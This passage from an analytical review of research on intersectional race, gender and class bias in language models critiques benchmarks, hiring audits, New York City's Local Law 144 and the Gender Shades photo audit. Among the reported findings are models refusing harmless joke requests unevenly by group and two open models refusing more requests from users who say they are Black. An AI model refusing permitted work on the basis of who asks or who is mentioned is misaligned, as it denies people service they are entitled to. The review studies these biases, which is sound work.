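Confidence also fell when Khan and colleagues added a marker of privilege. They suggest that models had memorised familiar sentences instead of reasoning about them, so any added word lowered their confidence. This is plausible, since *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* also raises the concern that WinoBias may be in the training data of current models. A fair test of "poor woman" therefore needs "rich woman" as its comparison, because comparing it with plain "woman" would mix the effect of poverty with the effect of an extra word.

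A model that makes more mistakes about a group should be less confident about that group, so lower confidence is not always a fault. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) therefore measured how well confidence matched accuracy in pronoun tasks, and found a poorer match for female pronouns than for male ones in most of the models it tested. Repeating that measurement by race or class as well as gender would show which groups a model's confidence is misleading for.

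### Questions that models decline to answer

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes. In one item, a Black man and then a white woman approach the narrator, and the question is which of them was trying to buy drugs. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "unknown". The clear version adds that the man was lost and the woman wanted to buy drugs.

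*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* tested six models on BBQ questions that combine race with gender or class. The table shows how often each model correctly chose "unknown" for the ambiguous questions.

| Model | Race and gender | Race and class |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 24% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 | 99% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 89% |
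| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 89% |

Five of the six models answered the race and gender questions almost perfectly, which leaves very few errors to analyse. A model that answers "unknown" to 99% of the 2,616 ambiguous questions gives any other answer only about 26 times. The questions use fifteen racial and ethnic labels and two genders, which make up to thirty groups. Across thirty groups, 26 answers average less than one per group.

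Fairness measures then give strange results. Differential fairness compares the rates at which groups receive a favourable answer. Claude named nobody, so every group had a rate of zero and the model scored as perfectly fair. GPT-4o named a few people, so some groups had a rate of zero and others had a rate slightly above it. The ratio between these rates was infinite, so the model scored as infinitely unfair.

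The study's other measure, subgroup fairness, was close to zero for every model, but that is almost inevitable because it weights groups by size. If thirty groups were equally common, the score could never exceed 0.033, however badly a model treated one of them.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal stereotyped answers that it gives only rarely. The researchers asked each model 448 of the questions, repeating each one twenty times. Of these, 112 were ambiguous questions with a negative slant, such as who stole something. Llama 3 gave a stereotyped answer at least once to all 112, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 12, GPT-4o to 5 and Claude to none. These figures combine the race-gender and race-class questions, so they do not show which combination led to the stereotyped answers.

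Models do give definite answers to the clear questions. On race and class, they did better when the right answer fitted a stereotype. GPT-4o, for example, got 79% of those questions right, compared with 67% of the questions where the right answer went against a stereotype. The paper reports the reverse for race and gender in five of the six models, but those figures need checking because, for all six models, the accuracy on questions that went against a stereotype matches the bias score in the next column to two decimal places. One column may have been copied into the other by mistake.

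The bias scores for race and gender are also hard to interpret, because a model that made no mistakes would have had a high bias score too. GPT-4o scored 0.98 out of a possible 1, which means that 99% of its committed answers fitted the stereotype, but it also got 91% of the questions right. This is possible only if the stereotyped answer was correct for at least nine questions in ten.

Another problem is that the researchers kept only questions in which the two people differ in both attributes. A Black man is paired with a white woman, but never with a Black woman or a white man. Measuring the gender gap among Black people requires questions that pair a Black man with a Black woman, so a study of interactions should restore the removed questions.

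### The same identities in different contexts

Psychologists expect the importance of race or gender to vary with the situation. *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Japanese benchmark to test this in language models. Its BBQ-style questions covered renting a home, finding a marriage partner, academic research and everyday manners. Two sociologists helped choose situations in which people in Japan experience small, often unintended slights. The profiles combined attributes such as gender, nationality, age and salary.

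GPT-4o again chose "unknown" for nearly all the ambiguous questions. It got only 58% of the clear questions right, and 22% of the clear questions about manners, perhaps because it chose "unknown" for those too. The team therefore looked for patterns in four versions of Swallow, a Japanese model that guessed more often.

The Swallow models mostly chose the woman over the transgender person on matching in the marriage market, regardless of the other details in the profiles. On doctorates in the humanities, two of the four versions chose the woman over the man. They switched to the man when both people were American, and back to the woman when both were American and earned 5 million yen.

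Yanaka and colleagues conclude that the same combination of attributes can produce different bias in different contexts. The idea is reasonable, but their main example does not test it. It compares a woman with a transgender person in one context and a woman with a man in the other, so the difference could come from the people being compared instead of the context. The switches within the humanities questions are better evidence that attributes combine in complicated ways, but the team acknowledges that it had too few questions for each combination to run statistical tests. Asking about the same two people in both contexts, with many wordings, would show whether context changes the bias.

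### Who is telling the joke

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an interaction between race and gender. It keeps the joke the same and changes who tells it and who hears it. A follow-up experiment used 100 jokes that mention no social group, with speakers and listeners who were Black or white and female or male. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o classified the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain.

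Claude judged white speakers malicious more often than Black speakers. The gap was 18.0 percentage points among men and 11.3 among women, so

interaction = 18.0 − 11.3 = 6.7 points

Race affected Claude's responses about both women and men, but it also interacted with gender because the racial gap differed in size between the two. If the gap had been 14.7 points for both, the average effect of race would have been the same, but there would have been no interaction.

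Kim, Son and colleagues also report that Claude judged men malicious 5.0 points more often than women on average.

| Speaker | Malicious judgements compared with Black women |
|---|---|
| Black women | 0 |
| Black men | +1.7 points |
| White women | +11.3 points |
| White men | +19.7 points |

Adding the 1.7 points for being a man to the 11.3 for being white would put white men at 13.0. Claude's judgments of white men were 6.7 points harsher than that, so the gender gap was 8.4 points among white speakers and 1.7 among Black speakers. None of the three hypotheses about disadvantaged people was meant to predict this penalty for belonging to two advantaged groups.

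The racial gap is probably larger among men as a ratio too, not just in percentage points. The ratios for men and women would be equal only if Claude judged Black women's jokes malicious about 3% of the time. In the study's main experiment, five models judged Black speakers malicious far more often than that when they joked with white listeners, in about 26% of cases on average.

A bigger worry is that the interaction could be due to chance. The paper calls it significant but reports no test of it. Each speaker appears with 100 jokes and three kinds of listener, which gives 300 judgements. If about 30% of those judgements were "malicious" and all were independent, the interaction would have a standard error of about 5.3 points, so an interaction of 6.7 points would not be convincing. The true standard error is probably smaller because every speaker tells the same jokes, which a test comparing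 speakers joke by joke would take into account. The interaction may also be specific to Claude, since GPT-4o's judgements were close to additive.

The choice of listeners could explain some of the racial gap. Speakers never addressed someone of their own race and gender, so two-thirds of white speakers' listeners were Black, compared with one-third of Black speakers' listeners. Models may be more likely to treat a joke as suspect when the listener is Black, whoever tells it.

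### Wealth and gender

Kim, Son and colleagues ran the same experiment with rich and poor speakers. They scored a malicious judgement as 1, an uncertain one as 0 and a benign one as −1, then compared each conversation with a version in which the speaker and listener were swapped. When a wealthy woman told a joke to a poor man, Claude's score was 0.31 higher than when he told her the same joke. GPT-4o's score was 0.24 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

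The team calls this a non-additive effect because wealth outweighed the models' usual tendency to judge women less harshly than men. But one effect can outweigh another without interacting with it. In Claude's results, the wealth gap was nearly the same between two men (0.39) as between two women (0.45). The gender gap was 0.06 between poor people and 0.03 between wealthy people. A large wealth effect plus a small gender effect is enough to put wealthy women above poor men. The same scores do suggest that race interacts with gender, since the racial gap was 0.42 between men and 0.32 between women.

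Wealth also had a strong effect when models were asked to write jokes. Claude refused requests for jokes by a wealthy person about a poor person 67.5 points more often than the reverse. The difference was 32.5 points for men joking about women and 16.3 points for white people joking about Black people. For Grok 4, the difference by wealth was only 3.8 points.

Many people would defend these refusals, because mocking someone with less power usually does more harm. That defence is weaker for the judgements of intent, because those jokes had nothing to do with anyone's wealth, race or gender. A model that judges a harmless joke to be malicious because of who told it is relying on a stereotype, even if the teller is rich or white.

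### Profiles that combine many attributes

Some researchers give a model a whole profile instead of one or two labels, which is more realistic but often makes interactions impossible to find. Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Influences*, compared six characters, including a Black woman with a disability in corporate America and a young male gamer. These two differ in so many ways that no one can tell which difference or combination changed a model's answers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) has a more useful design, with 24 combined groups, such as "Mexican men", built from groups that models protected strongly or weakly when each was named alone. Researchers can compare the result for "Mexican men" with the separate results for Mexicans and for men.

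Class is central to *Compounding Disadvantage*, in which Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to imaginary students in India and the United States. The student profiles varied by gender and disability in both countries. The Indian profiles also varied by caste, income, language of schooling, type of college and several other attributes, and the American ones by attributes including race, income and type of school. The team used formulas based on word and sentence length to measure the school grade needed to read each explanation.

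Every model gave simpler explanations to lower-income students in both countries. In India, the language of instruction had the largest effect, with students taught in English receiving more complex explanations. Even at the elite Indian Institutes of Technology, students from poor families or oppressed castes received explanations about 0.9 grade levels below those for their more privileged classmates.

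The difference between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. Gupta and colleagues say that disadvantages "compound non-additively" because this gap is larger than any single attribute predicts. But seven attributes that each lowered the level by just over a third of a grade would add up to the same gap without any interaction. Testing for an interaction would require comparing the 2.55-level gap with the sum of the attributes' separate effects.

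The same data could show whether low income disadvantages women more than men, though not very precisely. The team tested 100 of roughly 5,000 possible profiles per country. With three genders and three income levels, each combination of gender and income has only about eleven profiles, and these also differ in caste or race, college and much else.

The models had no information about these students' ability, so they used income and language as a substitute for it. A capable student from a poor family might never learn that a fuller explanation was available. A simpler explanation is not always worse, though, and a reading formula doesn't measure the quality of the mathematics.

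### What a stated identity cannot measure

When researchers specify identities in the prompts, they decide how often each group appears. GPT-2, for example, had to complete as many sentences about Black women as about white men. Such tests can show how a model portrays Black women, but not whether it would leave them out if the prompts didn't specify an identity.

A researcher who wants to measure omission has to let the model invent the people. One could ask for thousands of stories about a doctor and a patient and record each character's apparent gender and race. Suppose 40% of the characters were women and 10% were Black. If gender and race were unrelated, about 4% of the characters should be Black women. A much lower figure would be the kind of invisibility that psychologists describe. Counting the doctors and patients separately would show whether Black women appear mainly in the role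 with less power. The method's main weakness is that a name may be the only clue to a character's race, and names are an uncertain guide.

A model can also exclude a disadvantaged group by refusing harmless jokes about it more often than jokes about other groups. The group then appears less often in a kind of writing that everyone else can enjoy. Kim, Son and colleagues count this exclusion as a harm in its own right.

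### Do models behave better when identity is stated?

Safety-trained models often treat Black people better when a prompt states their race than when dialect implies it, as GPT-4 did in Hofmann and colleagues' experiments. Safety training may also partly explain the near-perfect scores on ambiguous BBQ questions.

This does not always hold, however. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, stating an identity changed GPT-2's choice of jobs more than a first name did. GPT-2 had no such safety training, so a clear label probably evoked a stronger stereotype. The comparison is loose, because the labels named American ethnic groups while the names came from five parts of the world. In newer models, stating that someone speaks a German dialect usually produced more bias than showing the dialect. Two open models also refused more requests from users who said they were Black. In the humour study, stated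 labels made Claude harsher towards white men.

Stating an identity therefore strengthens its effect, but the direction depends on what the model has learned about that label. *Calibrated?* (2026) added sexual orientation and religion to medical questions using one fixed sentence, and cautions that placing the label elsewhere or only implying the identity could produce larger or smaller effects.

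None of these studies compares stated and implied identity for all four combinations of race and gender. An experiment could give the same model three descriptions of one person, using a label in the first, a name in the second and a dialect in the third. The interaction between race and gender could differ between the label and the other cues if safety training covers "Black" and "woman" but has rarely covered the two together.

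## Hiring experiments with names, and audits of hiring tools

Job applications rarely state the applicant's race, but nearly all of them include a name, and researchers have long used names to test employers for discrimination. In a *correspondence audit*, they invent applicants, send employers applications that are identical except for the name or a similar cue, and count the replies. They assign the names at random, so a consistent difference in replies must come from the names. Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, which can process hundreds of thousands of applications without taking up recruiters' time.

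### How employers respond to names

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compares models with two audits of American employers. One is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, whose names Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reused. Its 50% advantage for white names was a gap of about 3.2 percentage points in callback rates. A later audit sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Both figures combine women and men.

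Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, do separate them. In 2016 and 2017 they sent 36,880 applications from imaginary new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements, four to each. About 15% of the applications received a callback, such as an invitation to interview. The table shows how far each group's callback rate was above or below that of white men.

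| Applicants | All jobs | Management jobs |
|---|---|---|
| White women | −0.4 points | −3.3 points |
| Black men | −2.1 points | −5.1 points |
| Black women | −1.4 points | −4.6 points |
| Hispanic men | −0.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Hispanic women | +0.4 points | −2.2 points |

Across all jobs, the gap between Black and white applicants was 2.1 points among men and 1.0 among women (1.4 − 0.4), so the interaction is 1.1 points. Its standard error, calculated from the published ones, is about 0.7, so it could be due to chance. In management, the racial gap was 5.1 points among men and 1.3 among women. That interaction of 3.8 points is about twice its standard error, so its statistical significance is borderline.

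The interaction between race and gender remains when callbacks are compared as ratios. In management, Black men got 0.72 times as many callbacks as white men, and white women got 0.82 times as many. If the two penalties multiplied, Black women would have got 0.59 times as many as white men, but they got at least 0.72 times as many. The subordinate male target hypothesis predicts a larger racial gap among men, but the figures fit equally well with a simpler description, that employers hiring managers preferred white men to almost everyone else.

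In office and administrative jobs, however, the racial gap was larger among women (2.7 points) than among men (1.7), but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The study is large, but it used only two names for each group. Its result for Black men comes entirely from the names Darius Jackson and Xavier Washington, so it may not hold for other names.

Braun and colleagues also randomly assigned credentials to applicants. A sales internship narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points in jobs that employers can screen by checkable criteria, but made no difference in jobs that depend more on a recruiter's judgement. Asking a language model for its overall impression of a candidate may be closer to using a recruiter's judgement than to checking criteria, although people often defend automated screening by saying that it applies fixed criteria.

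### Three studies of models, with three different results

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, treated hiring as a search problem. They took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and put different first names at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams. They used three embedding models to measure how similar each résumé was to each job description, then selected the most similar 10% and checked whether one group was overrepresented. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for each combination of model and occupation.

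In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Education, experience and skills varied at random, so on average they were the same for every group.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues most resembled the audits of employers. They gave fourteen chat models a real job posting and a candidate's profile, and asked them to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to call the candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, with a Black name on one and a white name on the other.

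| Study | Black and white names | Women's and men's names |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | White favoured in 85.1% of tests, Black in 8.6% | Men favoured in 51.9% of tests, women in 11.1% |
| An and colleagues | White 0.07 points higher out of 100 | Women 0.45 points higher out of 100 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 model | White called back 2.1 points more often | Men called back 1.9 points more often |
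| Gao and colleagues, later models | No clear gap, or Black favoured by up to 3.0 points | No clear gap, or women favoured by up to 5.8 points |

The rows use different units. Wilson and Caliskan's percentages show how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was. A model that favoured white names very slightly in every occupation could reach 100%. The 27 tests are also not fully independent, because all three models are derived from Mistral-7B.

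### How Black men compare with Black women

Wilson and Caliskan also compared the four groups in pairs.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |

The models favored white men's names over Black men's in every test, but favored white women's names over Black women's in about half. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that adding separate race and gender biases cannot explain the results. They are probably right, but showing this requires the selection rates of all four groups, not just counts of significant tests.

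The pairwise results also fit poorly with the overall gender result. The models favoured women's names more often than men's among both white and Black candidates, yet favoured men's names more often when the races were pooled. This is technically possible, since each test selects the top 10% from a different pool, but the paper does not explain it. The finding that the models favoured women in only 11% of tests is therefore a poor guide to how women compared with men of the same race.

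An and colleagues found that, compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower.

interaction = (0.379 − (−0.303)) − (0.223 − 0) = 0.459 points

The advantage for women was about three times as large among Black candidates (0.68 points) as among white ones (0.22). GPT-3.5 scored Black men below white men but Black women above white women, so no change of scale would remove the interaction between race and gender. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because the significance level reported for the average racial difference implies that the 0.459-point difference between the two advantages is at least five standard errors from zero.

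These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of candidates, the chance of an interview would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) is the team's own summary of later work, which extends the study to five models. All five favoured women, and most scored Black men below white men.

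Gao and colleagues had the data to test this on much newer models. To study gender, they built profiles for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and each of thirteen models judged 24,024 profiles from each group. But they report only one racial gap, for women and men together, and one gender gap, for Black and white candidates together, so readers can't compare how Black men and Black women fared.

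A racial gap averaged over men and women can hide a disadvantage that affects only Black men. In An and colleagues' study, with the same cut-off of 80, GPT-3.5 favoured white candidates by 1.4 points among men and Black candidates by 0.3 points among women, which averages to a white advantage of about half a point. Several of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study have racial gaps close to zero. This could mean that they treat Black and white names alike, or that they penalise Black men and favour Black women by similar amounts.

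Publishing four callback rates for each model would settle the question. The study is large enough for this, even though an interaction has about twice the standard error of the average gender gap. For GPT-4o-mini, the interaction's standard error would be about 0.2 points, so an interaction of half a point would be clearly detectable.

### What could explain the disagreement

Wilson and Caliskan's main result depends on how common the names are. They wanted a realistic mix, so they picked white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, roughly the ratio of white to Black people in the United States. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, and Black names were favored in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%.

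The two sets of names measure different things. If rare names lower an applicant's rank and Black applicants more often have rare names, Black applicants are disadvantaged whatever the model has learned about race. But the matched names are the better test of whether the model responds to race itself, and the main finding does not hold with them. The frequency counts are also rough, because the lists include "May", "Hope", "Virginia" and "Kenya", which mostly appear in text as something other than first names.

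A slight preference can decide a close choice even if it has little effect on scores. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 chat models choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and then choose again with the names swapped. The models picked the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, those with women's names scored negligibly higher.

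Scores are coarse, which probably explains much of this. An and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 most often gave multiples of five, so a preference worth a fraction of a point would seldom change a score. Ranking does not explain the direction of the bias, however, since Rozado's models favoured women while Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models favoured men overall.

Embedding models learn to place matching texts near each other, while chat models get safety training. According to the VoxDev article, such training may have overcompensated for some biases while introducing others. That would be consistent with embedding models penalising Black names and chat models not doing so, but none of these studies tested both kinds of model on the same résumés and names.

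Gao and colleagues think bias reversed as developers changed how they trained their models. Their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which answered "yes" for 91% of candidates. They also argue that a common cause moved models towards both Black and female candidates, because the racial and gender gaps are correlated across models. Based on their published figures, the correlation is about 0.3, but it falls to about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the newer models, a preference for Black names therefore does not predict a preference for women.

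GPT-3.5 favoured women in An and colleagues' study and men in Gao and colleagues', so model generation cannot explain this conflict, the sharpest in the results. Similarly, *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither.

The instructions in the prompt and the format of the résumé may also affect the results. An and colleagues found that adding a full job posting made little difference. But *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that gaps in interview rates reached 12% when the researchers added realistic details, including company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black and female candidates,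 and simple instructions to avoid bias no longer worked. Neutralising the directions that represented race and gender inside the models usually cut the gaps to below 1%.

The wording of a job advertisement may matter too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, notes that most recent research finds a preference for women, but that in other work ChatGPT echoed the gendered language of job postings when it judged candidates. The paper suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed.

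The order of the candidates can matter as much as their identity. Most of the models Rozado tested tended to pick whichever candidate came first. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a preregistered audit in which ties and order preferences were comparable to the demographic effects the researchers were trying to measure.

In Gao and colleagues' tables, GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of candidates in the race experiment and 45% in the gender experiment, although the paper describes the same postings and prompt for both. The model's measured bias was below one point in each. Whatever caused the 32-point difference affected callbacks far more than the names did, and the paper does not identify it.

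Together, the studies support a narrower conclusion than the one in any of their abstracts. Chat models released since 2024 tend to favour women slightly when the résumés are equal. There is good evidence that GPT-3.5 treats Black men worse than Black women, and suggestive evidence that the embedding models do. The largest study of newer models doesn't settle whether they do too.

### Decisions that change without favouring a group

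A model can have no average bias and still treat identical candidates differently because of their names. Suppose it accepts one résumé for an interview under the name Emily and rejects it under the name Keisha, then does the reverse with the next résumé. Both names have the same acceptance rate, but changing the name changed the decision on each résumé.

Gao and colleagues' data suggest that this happens often. GPT-oss-120b showed no significant racial gap, yet it gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 of the 24,024 pairs. It called back so few people that about 45% of its callbacks went to a candidate whose otherwise identical counterpart it rejected. GPT-5.4-mini, which also showed no significant gap, gave different answers in 7% of pairs. The two names in a pair differed in more than race, so swapping one white name for another might have changed just as many decisions.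 Testing this would show how much of the instability is related to race.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studies an earlier step in hiring, in which employers increasingly have a model summarise each résumé for a recruiter or another model. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented résumés with names from eight groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women and men. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that judged how well the candidate suited the job.

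On average, the names made little difference, with the groups' summaries differing by less than one word in length and by less than 0.01 on a tone scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). But the fourth sentence varied more at the extremes, particularly with the three open models. In a simulated hiring process, where another model judged candidates from these summaries, this variation made decisions unstable but didn't consistently help or hurt any group.

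Language models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice. They found that summaries differed more between names than between two runs with the same name. But the differences in wording were small, and a model made the hiring decisions, so the effect on a human recruiter is unknown.

The usual audits compare group averages, so they can easily miss decisions that change when one name is swapped for another from the same group. This instability is an intersectional bias only if it affects some groups more than others. For example, if decisions about Black women changed more often than decisions about white men, Black women would face a greater risk of arbitrary rejection even if both groups had the same average callback rate. An audit could measure this by counting how many decisions change after such swaps in each group.

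### What else a name reveals

Researchers choose names to signal race and gender, but names can also suggest age, religion, nationality or class. Perceived class may explain part of a racial gap in these studies, as it may in the association tests.

Class can also make race and gender appear to interact when they don't. Suppose an employer or model penalises only names that sound working-class, and the list of Black men's names contains more of them than the other three lists. Black men would then have the lowest callback rate even though neither race nor gender had any effect of its own. A researcher who had not measured class would report a bias specific to Black men.

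Wilson and Caliskan's lists show how hard it is to balance names. Their Black men's names include Abdul, which may suggest a Muslim applicant, as well as Demetrius and Dewayne. The names also differ in how strongly they signal race. On a measure based on people's ratings, the examples printed for Black women range from 0.71 to 1.80, and those for Black men only from 0.67 to 0.97. A weaker racial signal should produce a smaller racial gap, which makes the larger gap among men more surprising. It may reflect a strong reaction to Black men, or a reaction to something else about these names.

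Braun and colleagues took more care than most. They chose first names of similar popularity among people born between 1994 and 1996, which avoids comparing common names with very rare ones. They also added surnames that are more common among Black Americans, citing a survey in which adding such surnames raised the share of people who saw the applicant as Black from 75.0% to 82.5%. All their applicants had degrees from major public universities, which gives employers better information about education than a name does. The names may still have suggested different family backgrounds.

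The same experiment provides slight evidence that employers do respond to class. Study abroad raised callbacks by 0.8 points, but it did not narrow the gap between white men and other applicants in the jobs where internships and programming skills narrowed it. The team suggests that study abroad signals a family's resources rather than an applicant's ability.

A better design would use both names that people rate as working-class and names they rate as middle-class within each of the four race and gender groups. Comparing the resulting eight groups would separate the effect of class from the interaction between race and gender. Researchers could also keep the names fixed and vary another sign of class, such as an address or a hobby.

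Separating race from class helps explain a bias, but matters less for deciding whether the bias does harm. An applicant rejected because a model associates the name Latisha with poverty still misses out on the job, and if Black women are more likely to have such names, they are also more likely to be rejected for this reason.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Outsiders can run experiments on a chatbot, but they usually can't test the software an employer has bought. Lawsuits are one way to examine it. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York City requires employers to publish figures even if no one has sued.

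Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion, and *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. An auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

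Auditors use a similar ratio for tools that score people instead of selecting them. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that auditors must calculate the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Black women and white men. The two invented firms described at the start show why the combinations matter.

| Group | Firm A, hired | Firm A, ratio | Firm B, hired | Firm B, ratio |
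|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 1.00 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Women | 28% | 0.93 | 19% | 0.76 |
| White applicants | 30% | 1.00 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 28% | 0.93 | 19% | 0.76 |
| White men | 30% | 1.00 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 30% | 1.00 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 30% | 1.00 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 0.33 |

At Firm A, the ratios for women and for Black applicants are both 0.93, above the four-fifths guideline in US employment law. The ratio for Black women, visible only in the combined categories, is 0.33. The law's combined categories therefore expose the kind of case that the court in *DeGraffenreid* missed.

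The ratios are also enough to calculate an interaction, because all four combined groups share the same denominator:

Firm A: (0.33 − 1.00) − (1.00 − 1.00) = −0.67

Firm B: (0.33 − 0.67) − (0.67 − 1.00) = 0

Multiplying Firm A's −0.67 by the top selection rate of 30% gives the 20-point interaction calculated earlier. A city rule therefore requires the comparison that Gao and colleagues' paper leaves out.

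Impact ratios do not replace correspondence audits, though, because they are normally calculated from historical data on real applicants, who differ in more than their names. A low ratio may reflect differences in qualifications, and a tool with a ratio of 1 may still discriminate against a group whose members were better qualified. *Fairness Is Not Enough* adds that a tool can score well because it cannot judge applicants at all. A tool that picks people at random, for example, would have impact ratios close to 1. Several of the chatbots the paper tested looked relatively unbiased but could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

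Commercial figures also often cover only one attribute at a time. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites a study of about 400,000 candidates on one hiring platform, by researchers affiliated with the platform. The study reports ratios of 0.93 for Black against white candidates and 0.98 for women against men. As Firm A shows, ratios like these are compatible with very poor treatment of Black women.

The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to Mintz (2023), the published summary must then justify the omission and still give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. If only 20 Black women had applied to Firm A, they would have been 1.5% of its applicants, and the auditor could have left out their ratio. A reader could still calculate it by dividing their published rate of 10% by 30%, which gives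 0.33.

The exception has a sensible aim, since a ratio based on 20 people is unreliable, but a minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage. At a company with 100,000 applicants, a category just under 2% would be exempt despite containing almost 2,000 people, enough to estimate a selection rate of 10% to within about 1.3 points either way. At a company with 500 applicants, 15 people would make up 3%, so the auditor would have to publish their ratio.

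A bigger problem is that New York City has barely enforced the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcement. He called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one.

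These figures do not show how many employers break the law, because nobody knows how many use the tools it covers. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble recognising a breach when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often do not know that such a tool has screened them, so they have little reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Unless the department also finds a way to identify employers that disclose nothing, the published ratios will come mainly from companies willing to be audited.

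## Audits of gender classification from photographs

A photographed face usually gives clues to both skin tone and gender, so researchers can test image software on all four groups without adding a label. *Gender classification* software labels a face as female or male. *Face recognition* software, which companies often sell with it, checks whether two photographs show the same person.

The best-known audit of gender classification began when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was building an art installation with commercial face-tracking software. According to MIT News, she noticed what looked like bias in the program. Buolamwini (2019) told a US House committee in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* that facial analysis software had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. Her testimony also shows Microsoft's captioning software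 describing Michelle Obama as a "young man".

### Photographs of 1,270 politicians

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that existing photograph collections contained too few darker-skinned women for a useful test. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, covered 500 public figures, of whom 79.6% had lighter skin and only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a collection made for testing gender and age classifiers, 86.2% of people had lighter skin. Many collections also started with faces that software had detected in online pictures, so people whose faces the software tends to miss are less likely to be included.

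The two researchers therefore built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Politicians are public figures, and government websites publish their photographs under permissive licences. The six parliaments had high shares of women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. The collection has about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

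About 97% of the European politicians had lighter skin and 86% of the African ones had darker skin, so a difference in error rates between lighter- and darker-skinned people could come from the photographs instead of the people. The European portraits tended to be sharper, with less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose parliament had good portraits and members with both skin types. In this group, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. Differences in image quality between countries cannot explain that gap, though the South African group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women for comparison.

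### Grading skin tone

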